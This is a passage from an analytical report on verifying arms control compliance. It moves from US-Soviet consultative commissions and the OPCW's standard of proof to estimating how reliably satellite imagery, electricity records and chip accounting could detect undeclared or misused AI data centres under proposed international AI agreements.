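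Another objection is that the reports mix legal disputes with factual doubt. O'Neill's count of the disagreements over the 1987 charges shows how often they involved the meaning of the treaty. The modern definition of a concern still covers "factual or legal uncertainty" without separating the two. The distinction matters because an accused government that wants to clear itself needs to know whether to open a site to inspectors or argue about the text. Separate labels for factual and legal uncertainty would largely fix the problem without revealing any secrets.

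Defenders answer that governments cannot publish everything they know. If the United States explained how it detected a small Russian test, Russia could hide the next one better. Ford quotes the 1985 edition, whose drafters admitted leaving some compliance issues out of the public version. But Coats's account of the missile tests suggests that officials can sometimes publish their reasoning without revealing their sources.

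The other defence is that waiting for proof rewards cheating. In a message to Congress that accompanied one of the reports, Reagan complained that the Soviet Union had corrected none of its violations and said that no violation could be "a minor matter". The INF case partly supports this argument. Russia took its missile from flight tests to several deployed battalions while American officials first stayed silent and then repeated their finding. An earlier accusation might have helped, but most of the deployment came after 2014, by which time Washington had already stated the violation as a fact. The United States then lacked an effective response, and a lower standard of proof would not have provided one.

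The findings on Russian biological weapons raise a different doubt, that the State Department may have missed a violation. In 2005 it judged that Russia still had an offensive programme. In 2010 it saw no indication that Russian research had a banned purpose, and in 2020 it said only that it could not conclude that Russia had eliminated the old Soviet programme. By 2025 it was again asserting that Russia had an offensive programme, and it said Russia had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. If the 2025 finding is right, the department missed a continuing violation in 2010.

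Ford thinks the reports reflect Moscow's behaviour, which improved when relations with Washington were good and worsened when they were bad. But American officials are also more suspicious when relations are bad, and if they assume that violations are more likely, they will reach firmer findings from the same evidence. The findings could therefore have changed even if Russian conduct had not. New intelligence could also explain the changes. The public editions of the reports do not contain enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

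### "Reasonable grounds"

International inspectorates usually leave the final judgment to governments. IAEA inspectors concluded that a building Israel bombed in Syria in 2007 was "very likely" an undeclared nuclear reactor. The agency's board, made up of member governments, then voted in 2011 that Syria had not complied with its safeguards agreement.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention, states its standard of proof. Its investigators in Syria asked whether there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that an attack had happened and that a particular force had carried it out. This test, which many UN commissions of inquiry also use, requires enough reliable and consistent information for a sensible person to reach that conclusion. Judges at the International Criminal Court apply a test with the same name when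 they issue an arrest warrant, but they need proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

The standard is therefore not especially high, and "reasonable grounds", like "has determined", has no numerical probability attached. The main difference is what the investigators publish. In January 2023 they found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Their long public report discussed the evidence and the rival theory that opponents of the government had staged the attack. Syria and Russia rejected the finding, and two former inspectors had already disputed an earlier OPCW report on Douma. But everyone in the dispute could see much of the evidence and the investigators' reasoning.

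The United States could not simply copy this method for a suspected test at Lop Nor. OPCW inspectors took samples in Douma, whereas most of the American case against China is secret intelligence. The United States could still say what standard it applies and which alternative explanations it has considered.

Governments have acted on findings that met only a modest standard. In April 2021, a year after OPCW investigators first blamed the Syrian air force for chemical attacks, the organisation's member states suspended Syria's right to vote.

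## Confidential talks about suspected violations, from 1972 to today

In the 1970s American and Soviet officials met privately in Geneva, where either side could ask about a puzzling silo or radar without calling it a violation. These talks let them raise a suspicion much earlier than in an American compliance report, where a charge usually appears only after the government has reached a finding.

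### The Standing Consultative Commission

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons, known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither allowed inspections, so each side watched the other with its own satellites and other instruments.

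The ABM Treaty also provided for a consultative commission, a standing and usually confidential body in which the parties raise and answer doubts about compliance. This Standing Consultative Commission was to consider compliance questions "and related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Including ambiguous situations let a government ask for an explanation while admitting that it did not know whether anything was wrong. The commission also drew up rules for scrapping old weapons. In a closed hearing, transcribed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the American commissioner Robert Buchheim said that compliance questions took up only a small part of the commission's time.

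Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and whatever advisers it wanted. They met at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's regulations of May 1973, the proceedings were private and the commission could not publish them without the express consent of both commissioners. Buchheim's predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, told the senators that this gave the commissioners no veto over their governments. The US government could still publish the results if it thought that was in its interest.

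The commission had no inspectors and could not punish anyone. *SCC*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that the commission could succeed only when both countries' leaders wanted a solution.

When American intelligence agencies reported a possible violation, officials from several departments compared the evidence with the text of the agreements, and the president decided whether to raise the matter in Geneva. Some cases never reached Geneva. In 1975, the government examined signs that the Soviet Union might be blinding American satellites, and analysts traced them to large fires along broken gas pipelines. The United States never asked the Soviet Union about them, but newspapers later reported the incidents as Soviet violations.

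### Silos, shelters and a radar

By September 1979 the United States had raised eight compliance questions in the commission and the Soviet Union six. The State Department's *SALT one, compliance* (1978) was an early public account of such questions. Another, which the department issued in July 1979 and the Senate committee reprinted, gave both sides' arguments in each case. The Carter administration was then seeking Senate approval of the next treaty, SALT II, so it had reason to present the commission as a success.

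One American question was about new Soviet silos. The Interim Agreement forbade both sides to start building fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. In 1973 American analysts found silos of an unfamiliar design under construction at several Soviet missile sites. Soviet officials said they were hardened control centres for launching missiles from other silos. The two sides discussed the matter in 1975 and 1976 while American intelligence agencies collected more evidence, and in early 1977 the United States accepted the explanation. The false alarm had taken about four years to clear. The United States did not have to take the Soviet answer on trust, but the answer probably helped by giving analysts a specific claim to check.

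The Soviet Union had a similar worry about American silos. The Interim Agreement banned deliberate concealment that impeded the other side's monitoring. Since 1962 American crews had put small shelters over Minuteman missile silos to keep out the weather while they worked. In 1973 they switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, roughly four times the size of the largest earlier type. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for up to four weeks. Soviet officials said the shelters could be deliberate concealment and their use should stop.

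The United States replied that the shelters were only for protection from the weather, but in early 1977 it reduced their size by almost half. Soviet officials said the smaller shelters still blocked their view. The Americans refused to do more until late 1978, when the Soviet side raised the subject again in the SALT II negotiations. The Soviets said the shelters made it harder to tell silos for single-warhead missiles from those for missiles with several warheads. In May 1979 the United States stopped using the shelters, and the two sides agreed to ban any that impeded monitoring.

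Graybeal thought this was the only legitimate Soviet complaint. The American explanation may well have been true, but satellites could not show what the shelters were for. The United States gave them up, so no one had to decide whether it had broken the agreement. This also made later false alarms less likely by ending an innocent activity that looked like cheating.

The dispute over the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence system, ended less clearly. The ABM Treaty forbade testing air-defence radars "in an ABM mode", because a country could otherwise turn its air defences into missile defences. In 1973 and 1974 the United States observed what seemed to be an SA-5 radar tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The Soviet Union could have been taking the first step in an upgrade, or it could have been measuring the missiles' paths during tests, a use of radars to which the United States had declared in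 1972 that it would not object.

American officials raised the matter in the commission. The Soviet side denied testing any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and pointed out that the treaty did not restrict radars used for range safety or test measurements. The tracking stopped soon afterwards.

That outcome is compatible with guilt or innocence. A government caught testing a forbidden radar would stop, but a government innocently using the radar as a convenient instrument might also stop if it could use another. The difference mattered little for American security, since an SA-5 defence against missiles would have needed much more testing and visible changes to other parts of the system. But the commission had ended a suspicious activity without establishing what it was, and critics could fairly say that nobody had been held accountable.

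In one case the Soviet Union admitted a breach before the United States had raised it. Under rules written by the commission, it could put new missile submarines to sea only if it scrapped older launchers on land within four months, and in early 1976 it was late with 41 of them. It promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to start no more sea trials of such submarines until then. The State Department reported that the Soviet Union kept both commitments, although the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson later claimed that the work had continued until October. Graybeal called the delay a clear violation of the rules, and the only one he knew of.

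Soviet reports to the commission could also correct American intelligence agencies' estimates. In 1975 the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would report six submarine launchers above the level at which it had to start scrapping old ones. It reported 23, and after checking, the agencies concluded that the Soviet figure was right.

### Why the commission lost standing

Buchheim told the senators that in every case the United States had raised, either the Soviet practice had stopped or later information had removed the concern. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, had written in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviet Union was violating its treaties repeatedly and flagrantly. Graybeal thought Laird had stretched the facts. Senator Edmund Muskie saw that secrecy gave Laird an advantage, because the public would more readily believe a specific charge than a general assurance that everything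 had been resolved.

The critics' strongest example was the SS-19, a Soviet missile much larger than the one it replaced. The Interim Agreement forbade converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet Union had refused to define "heavy". On the last day of the talks, the United States announced its own definition. It relied on that definition, which the Soviet Union had never accepted, when it complained in 1975 that the SS-19 was too big. The commission deferred the question to the SALT II negotiators, who defined "heavy" so that the SS-19 counted as light.

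The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that such gaps in the text came from Soviet interests in weapons under development, and that judging compliance legalistically could be self-defeating. This is a reasonable complaint about the agreement, but it does not show that the commission hid a violation, because there was no agreed limit for the SS-19 to violate.

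The Reagan administration preferred public charges. In April 1983, Pringle reported in *Reagan's accusations could destroy S.A.L.T. Treaty* that officials had leaked intelligence about two Soviet missile tests and were reluctant to take their complaints to the commission. William Jackson, a former arms control official, said that if they had been serious about SALT II, they would have tried to resolve the matter there first. Buchheim had warned in 1979 that Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but would react badly to the same charge in public.

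The dispute over the second of those missiles, the SS-25, shows how the talks stalled. SALT II, which both governments said they would respect although the United States never ratified it, allowed each side one new type of long-range missile. The Soviet Union had already used its allowance and called the SS-25 a modernised SS-13. The treaty allowed this only if, among other things, the two missiles' throw-weights (roughly the load each could deliver) differed by no more than 5%. The United States put the difference at around 90%. Soviet officials replied that the Americans had counted test instruments on the new missile and left out equipment on the old one.

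In *Arms Control Discourse*, a thesis on the commission, Everard puts most of the blame on Washington. He notes that the two sides signed no agreements there during Reagan's first term, and cites an account in which the Americans simply demanded that the Soviet Union end the programme. But by the same account, the Soviet side never supplied the weights that might have supported its case. It also encrypted the radio data from its missile tests and asked which channels the Americans needed. The Americans refused to say, because the answer would have revealed how they monitored the tests.

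The commission stayed open. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 243* (1986) reorganised the American side of it, and the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260* quotes Reagan as saying that the two countries had had "extensive exchanges" about Soviet non-compliance there. Public charges also served a purpose that private talks did not, because a government that wants its allies to help it respond has to show them evidence. In October 1985 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, showed photographs and charts of alleged violations to NATO ministers, several of whom found them convincing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Uses Photos, Charts to Tell NATO That Soviets Violate Arms Pacts*.

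Publicity alone cannot explain the commission's decline. Before its special session in early 1975, several widely read publications speculated about the Soviet violations it would discuss, and the Soviet side complained. The Soviet side objected again in March 1978, after the United States had published a paper on compliance, but the commission went on working. In 1983 officials were leaking charges that they were reluctant to take to the commission, so a Soviet explanation would have looked like a retreat under pressure. The defenders were probably right that this damaged the commission, but by then the two governments also wanted less from it. The Soviet Union took six years to admit the violation at Krasnoyarsk, which was real, despite both private talks and public charges.

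### The commissions and procedures that followed

Later treaties kept the idea of a private question but changed who could ask it and what happened next:

| Forum | Who may call for it | Deadline | Secrecy | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing Consultative Commission (1972) | Either side | "As soon as possible" after reasonable notice | Private unless both commissioners agree | Left to governments |
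| Special Verification Commission, intermediate-range missiles (1987) | Either side | None in the treaty article that created it | Private | Left to governments |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission, New START (2010) | Either side | At least two sessions a year unless both agree otherwise | Confidential unless both agree | Left to governments |
| Clarification under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member state | Answer within 10 days | Private between two states; other members learn of requests made through the Executive Council | Special meetings; inspection on demand |
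| Consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention | Any member state | Formal meeting within 60 days | Open to all member states | Complaint to the UN Security Council |

Either side in the American-Russian commissions could ask for a meeting but could not make the other give a useful answer. American diplomats first raised Russia's banned cruise missile privately in May 2013. The Special Verification Commission did not discuss it until November 2016, at its first session in 13 years. The commission met again in December 2017 without settling the matter, and was dissolved when the treaty ended in August 2019.

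The commission for New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, had more information to work with because the two sides also exchanged data and inspected each other's bases. Russia used the commission to complain that it could not confirm the conversion of 56 American submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers that the United States no longer counted under the treaty. The complaint resembled Soviet ones from the 1970s, but the two sides never fully resolved it. In November 2022 Russia called off a session due to open in Cairo, and the following February it suspended its participation in the treaty.

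When New START expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia lost their last commission with a duty to discuss compliance on strategic weapons. They had already lost the inspections and data exchanges that gave its members facts to discuss. The United States and China have never had such a commission, so their 2026 talks about the suspected test at Lop Nor depended on both governments' willingness to hold them.

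The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter. A state that receives a request for clarification has ten days to supply enough information to resolve the doubt and explain how it does so. If the answer is inadequate, the requesting state can go to the convention's Executive Council of 41 member governments, and after 60 days can ask for a special session of all the members. At any stage, it can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in the other state, though no government is known to have done so. The council can stop such an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

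The deadline ensures a reply, but not necessarily a good one. In March 2018, after a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, the British prime minister gave Russia until the end of the next day to explain. Russia complained that Britain had bypassed the ten-day procedure. In October 2021, Britain and more than 40 other members used the procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within days, largely with questions of its own.

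The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and it only commits members to consult one another about problems. In 1986 the members agreed that any member could call a consultative meeting, and in 1991 they added a detailed procedure and the 60-day limit. Cuba was the first to use the procedure, in 1997. It accused the United States of releasing a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, from a State Department aircraft that had crossed the island in October 1996. The crew of a Cuban airliner had seen the plane give off a mist, and the insect appeared in nearby fields two months later. The American government said its pilot had made smoke to show the airliner where he was.

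The members met in August 1997, ten months after the flight. The insect was already present on neighbouring islands, so its arrival in Cuba was weak evidence of an attack, and by then nobody could test the mist. In December the British diplomat who had chaired the meeting reported that the subject was too complex, and too much time had passed, to reach a definite conclusion. Cuba had received a hearing under the procedure, but the members had no investigators to collect evidence while it was fresh.

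Russia called the second such meeting in 2022, four months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It alleged that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were doing military biological work. The United States and Ukraine answered that the laboratories studied and monitored disease. The members reached no consensus, so Russia took the complaint to the Security Council and asked for an investigation. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while three countries voted against and ten abstained.

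Both complaints were public before the members met, so the meetings had little of the benefit of asking privately. The accuser could not drop the charge without embarrassment, and the accused had to answer in front of every other member. A government that wants to publicise a charge may find such a meeting useful, whether its evidence is strong or weak.

### Privacy and the threshold for asking

A government can raise more violations if it can ask about them in private, as the first section's rule for weighing harms shows. Suppose again that 1% of cases are violations and that the bell curves are three standard deviations apart. If asking a complying party in public does a quarter as much harm as missing a violation, the government should ask only when the likelihood ratio exceeds about 25. It then raises 67% of violations. If asking in private does only a twentieth as much harm as missing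 a violation, the required ratio falls to about 5, and the government raises 83% of violations. Its false alarm rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, but each false alarm does much less harm.

Asking extra questions has some drawbacks. Each one reveals something about what the questioner can see. Graybeal thought Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating, although he knew of no case in which the United States had held back a question to protect intelligence sources. A question can also prompt one in return. Buchheim said Soviet officials made sure that each side's complaints took up roughly equal time. They once asked about 177 American launchers that had been out of use since 1966. Graybeal thought they did so mainly to balance the American complaints. Buchheim was more sympathetic, because some of the launchers were still largely intact and the Americans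 were demanding thorough demolition from the Soviet Union.

A lower threshold for asking also does little to deter cheating if nothing follows from the answer, because deterrence depends on the penalty as well as on detection. A government that expects only a quiet conversation may risk the violation. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials are patiently pressing a complaint or have dropped it. The public had no way to judge this between 2010 and 2013, when the United States stated in its compliance reports that no issues had come up on intermediate-range missiles.

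Senator John Glenn found the same weakness in 1979. He feared that a president who had spent months promoting SALT II to the country would be slow to admit that the Soviet Union was breaking it. Graybeal answered that anyone who believed in the treaty would want to clear up doubts before they undermined it. Both motives are plausible, so Glenn asked what Congress could see. Six congressional committees received the understandings reached in the commission, and the intelligence committee could read the agencies' monitoring reports. But no committee received the minutes of the meetings where officials decided which suspicions to raise. A confidential list of the suspicions officials had dropped, with reasons, would have let those committees check for inaction without publicly accusing the Soviet Union.

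## Electricity use and satellite images as signs of undeclared AI data centres

In the 1970s, American and Soviet officials could question each other about silos and shelters because satellites had photographed them. An agreement to limit AI would need similar visible signs. Developers train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and several proposals would have states declare the sites that hold these chips so that inspectors could check what they are being used for. The monitor would also have to look for large undeclared sites. No such agreement is in force, so there is no record of real alarms to learn from.

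### What gives a site away

Analysts measure the size of an AI site in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW of electricity. They expect the load to be high and steady because the chips run day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. A monitor could look for this pattern in electricity companies' records if the companies agreed to share them.

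The chips turn this electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is often visible from above. According to its *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI identifies AI data centres in satellite images by looking for large fans on or around the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. It also uses the fans to estimate how much power the site uses. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. It thinks that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one type of cooler for another can cause a larger error, and once led to an implausible estimate of 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin.

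These signs fade as sites get smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Very unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | Found on 43% of US commercial buildings |

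The smallest of these sites would fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

### What else looks the same

Cryptocurrency mines are among the closest matches to AI data centres. Their computers also run continuously, so they have the same flat load and need the same kind of cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. That is an average of 75 MW each, enough for an AI site of 75,000 H100-equivalents. Infrared images do not remove the confusion. In January 2026 the satellite company SatVu released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the image showed heat from cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards, all of which an AI data centre also has.

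Cold stores, telephone exchanges, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also use power at a steady rate. Most of the factories should look different from a data centre from above, so satellite images would often rule them out. An ordinary cloud data centre is harder to rule out, because it can have the same fans, generators and substation as an AI site. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the size of a 10 MW load does not show whether a site's computers are running AI.

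Secrecy about a building's owner is weak evidence too. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, a newsletter from Cleanview, which tracks such projects in the United States, describes developers who use obscure holding companies to conceal their identity for as long as they can. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC.

A large AI site can also lack these signs even when nobody is trying to hide it. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI it can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

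### Clymer's classifier

In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies satellite images by whether they show a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but acknowledge that this conclusion depends on Clymer's analysis alone.

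The 10 MW boundary is approximate. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A program that detects half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites Clymer tested, or his program's false-positive rate, which is the share of other buildings it mistook for data centres. Without the false-positive rate, the perfect score above 10 MW means little, because a program that labelled every large building a data centre would get the same score.

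An experienced imagery analyst is more doubtful about searching for sites this way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that even very large data centres may look too generic to find unless their location is already known, and calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present". This is consistent with Clymer's result, since recognising data centres in a set of sample images is much easier than searching a whole country for one. Epoch AI usually starts with a news story or a company announcement. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, it found the site by searching images of the county for freshly cleared land and comparing the new buildings with an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

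Overhead images are much better for checking a known site than for finding an unknown one. In spring 2025, photographs taken from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. According to the federation, permits covered only 15.

### False alarms at two sizes

The number of false alarms depends on how many innocent sites the monitor has to sort through. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates that Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim made in 2023. For the calculation we also need a false-alarm rate and a number of hidden sites, and nobody has measured either:

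| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres above 10 MW worldwide | 335 to 1,325 | Estimate, with 70% confidence; probably too low |
| Data centres above 0.1 MW worldwide | 10,000 to 30,000 | Estimate |
| Detection above 10 MW | 100% | Measured by Clymer on one sample |
| Detection below 10 MW | 0 of 4 | Measured by Clymer on one sample |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | Assumption |
| Undeclared AI sites | 1 | Assumption |

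A false-alarm rate of 1% is optimistic. A test that only recognises data centres would raise an alarm at nearly every ordinary cloud site, so the monitor would need some further evidence to tell AI sites from the rest. Suppose that it has such evidence and that the hidden site does raise an alarm. If it can make ten inspections a year and picks among the alarms at random, the results are:

| | Above 10 MW | Above 0.1 MW |
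| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms | 3 to 13 | 100 to 300 |
| Chance that a given alarm is real | 23% to 7% | 1% to 0.3% |
| Chance that ten inspections reach the hidden site | 100% to 70% | 10% to 3% |

The inspectors could clear every alarm in a year or two at the larger size, but clearing 300 false alarms at the smaller size would take thirty years, and the test might not flag the hidden site at all. If the test detected only half of such small sites, the chance of finding the hidden one in the first year would be between 2% and 5%.

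Under the cost rule in the first section, a 7% chance that an alarm is real can easily be enough to justify asking for an explanation, but it is far too low to justify an accusation.

If there were only one hidden site, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.08% at the larger size (using the high estimate of 1,325 sites) or 0.003% at the smaller for most alarms to be real. To be 95% confident that a method met these limits, a tester would have to try it on about 4,000 innocent sites at the larger size, or 90,000 at the smaller, without a single false alarm.

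The figure of 300 is also too low for a search that relies on electricity records, because it counts only data centres. A steady load of 100 kW is ordinary for a business with large refrigerators or telecom equipment, and the United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial customers. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of one million such customers, it would have 10,000 false alarms. At the larger size, the 137 American mines could add about ten times the 13 false alarms in the table. But the US government has already identified those mines, so a monitor could check them once and keep the list.

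### A second check

Suppose the monitor checks the electricity records of every site that looked suspicious in satellite images, and that this second test is as accurate as the one in the first section. It has a 90% chance of confirming a real site and a 5% chance of wrongly confirming an innocent one. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it reduces 300 false alarms to 15. Ten inspections then have about a 56% chance of reaching the hidden site, up from 3%. At the larger size, fewer than one false alarm remains on average, so the inspectors can visit every confirmed site. Their chance of success rises from 70% to 90%, and they fail only when the second test misses the hidden site.

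Koopmanschap and Barten describe images and power records as independent. That is reasonable for a hospital with unusually large chillers, since its electricity use would probably show that it is a hospital. But a cryptocurrency mine looks suspicious in both for the same reason. If a quarter of the 300 false alarms came from mines and other sites that always look suspicious in both, about 86 would remain after the second check, and the chance of success would drop to about 10%.

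A better second check would use evidence about the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites, and suggests using documents from companies that supply data centres. Sales records can also help. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Such records often don't give the chips' location, but they could show that the owner of a suspicious building had bought no advanced AI chips. If the records were inconclusive, an inspector could examine the machines inside the building.

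### How many hidden sites to expect

The share of alarms that are real depends as much on the assumption of a single hidden site as on the false-alarm rate. If there were ten hidden sites above 10 MW and all were detected, about 43% of alarms would be real, given 13 false ones. If the ten were instead among the 30,000 smaller sites, about 3% of alarms would be real.

Figures on smuggling give some idea of how many hidden sites there could be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The middle estimate of 660,000 would fill 66 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. If all 66 existed and the monitor detected them, more than 80% of its alarms would be real. This is an extreme case, because smuggled chips may be in well-known data centres or scattered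 among many small ones. It still shows that a monitor should not assume that hidden sites are rare just because it has not found any yet.

An unsuccessful search should be more reassuring about large sites than small ones, because large sites are easier to find. Suppose a monitor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has one undeclared site. If a search with a 95% chance of finding a 10 MW site finds nothing, the monitor's estimate for a site of that size should fall to about 1%. For a smaller site that the search had only a 50% chance of finding, the estimate should fall to about 11%.

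### Why the thresholds would have to move

The number of innocent sites is growing. Cleanview counts more than 500 planned data centres in the United States alone. Bordelon, a Princeton University librarian, describes a commercial database of over 13,000 facilities worldwide, with entries up to early 2026. That total includes cryptocurrency mines and is not broken down by power, so it cannot show how outdated the 2023 estimates are.

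A monitor that keeps a record of the sites it has cleared can keep up with some growth in the number of data centres. Suppose the number rises by 10% a year from the high estimates. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the new sites would add one or two false alarms a year above 10 MW and about 30 a year above 0.1 MW. Ten inspections a year would be enough for the sites above 10 MW, but the backlog of smaller sites would grow every year. Clearances would also have to expire eventually, because owners could replace the machines.

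Searches for data centres are also improving. An earlier Epoch AI count, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, covered sites with 15% of the world's advanced AI chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30 to 79%). The two percentages are not exactly comparable, because one measures chips and the other computing capacity. Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits and news reports are easy to find.

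More efficient chips cause a different problem, because they need less power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Nebraska site now has 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 MW for its computers. It projects that the site will have 904,000 in 2028 and use 395 MW for them. The power needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents at the site would therefore fall from about 12 MW to 4.4 MW. If the older chips stay in place, the added ones would need only about 2.2 MW per 10,000. A new site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would then be of a size that Clymer's program missed. An alarm threshold of 10 MW would miss more computing every year, and lowering it would flag thousands more innocent buildings.

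Many proposed limits are below what satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in several proposals from 2025. A draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues would require monitoring starting at 16 H100 chips, which draw about 16 kW. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require a licence starting at roughly 50 H100-equivalents and ban sites above roughly 5,000. Anthony Aguirre's limits are ten times as high as Miotti's. Only Aguirre's ban, at about 50 MW, is clearly in the range where Clymer's program worked.

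For this reason, among others, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would concentrate on tracking chips, although they would also monitor buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a monitor could follow new chips from the factory. Developers are also learning to train one model across several data centres, so the size of one building is becoming a poorer guide to what its owner can do. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every new chip went to a monitored site, the monitor would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. It could then work through a few hundred false alarms without new ones arriving each year. But neither power records nor satellite images would reliably reveal small sites in that first search, and those sites could still hold chips sold before the tracking started.

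## Alarms inside declared AI data centres and the procedures proposed for them

A state could break a limit on AI without a hidden site, inside a data centre that it has declared. Inspectors would then know where to look, but they would have to find out whether all the chips are there and doing the work the operator reports. Their figures will seldom match the operator's exactly, so they need an alarm threshold, called a tolerance, which is the size of disagreement that they will ignore.

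Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses people at every mental task. Their 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains a draft treaty with detailed rules for declared AI data centres. The treaty would ban training runs (the computations that create a model) of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22.

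### Counting the chips

Under the draft, states would move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to a declared site. They would register the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and Thiergart would also have inspectors count the chips and install cameras to check that none leaves. An inspector could then calculate the chip version of material unaccounted for, which is the number of chips delivered minus the number removed and the number present.

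As with fuel assemblies at a reactor, the result should be zero. In practice, some chips fail and are sent away for repair, owners resell servers, and clerks mistype serial numbers. Scher and colleagues would treat a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. That stops a state from hiding good chips by reporting them broken, but every chip a technician throws away without a certificate becomes a discrepancy. The draft's articles do not say how many missing chips should raise an alarm.

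Suppose a site has 100,000 H100 chips and 0.1% of the entries wrongly make a chip seem missing. An honest operator will then appear about 100 chips short, with a standard deviation of 10. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is about 116 chips, and the test has only an even chance of detecting the removal of 16. If the true error rate is 0.12%, the honest operator will set off the alarm more often than not.

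Unlike plutonium, chips have serial numbers, so inspectors can look for each missing chip separately and clear it from the list rather than rely on the total. But a complete count does not show what the chips are computing.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting". The operator records what the chips did, the verifier checks the records, and the operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation.

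The draft treaty's figures imply that a violation at a large data centre could take very little time. Sixteen H100 chips would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, or about 11,700 chip-days. A site with 10,000 H100s could do the same work in 28 hours, which is 0.32% of a year. If 1% of the site's year were unaccounted for, three prohibited runs could fit in that time. At a site ten times as large, a prohibited run would take 0.03% of the year. Large reprocessing plants present the same difficulty.

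### Re-running declared work

The verifier can test the records by repeating some of the work, but the results can differ even when nobody has cheated. Computers round at each step of a calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Different chips and software add in different orders. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same request 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it was set to choose the most likely word each time.

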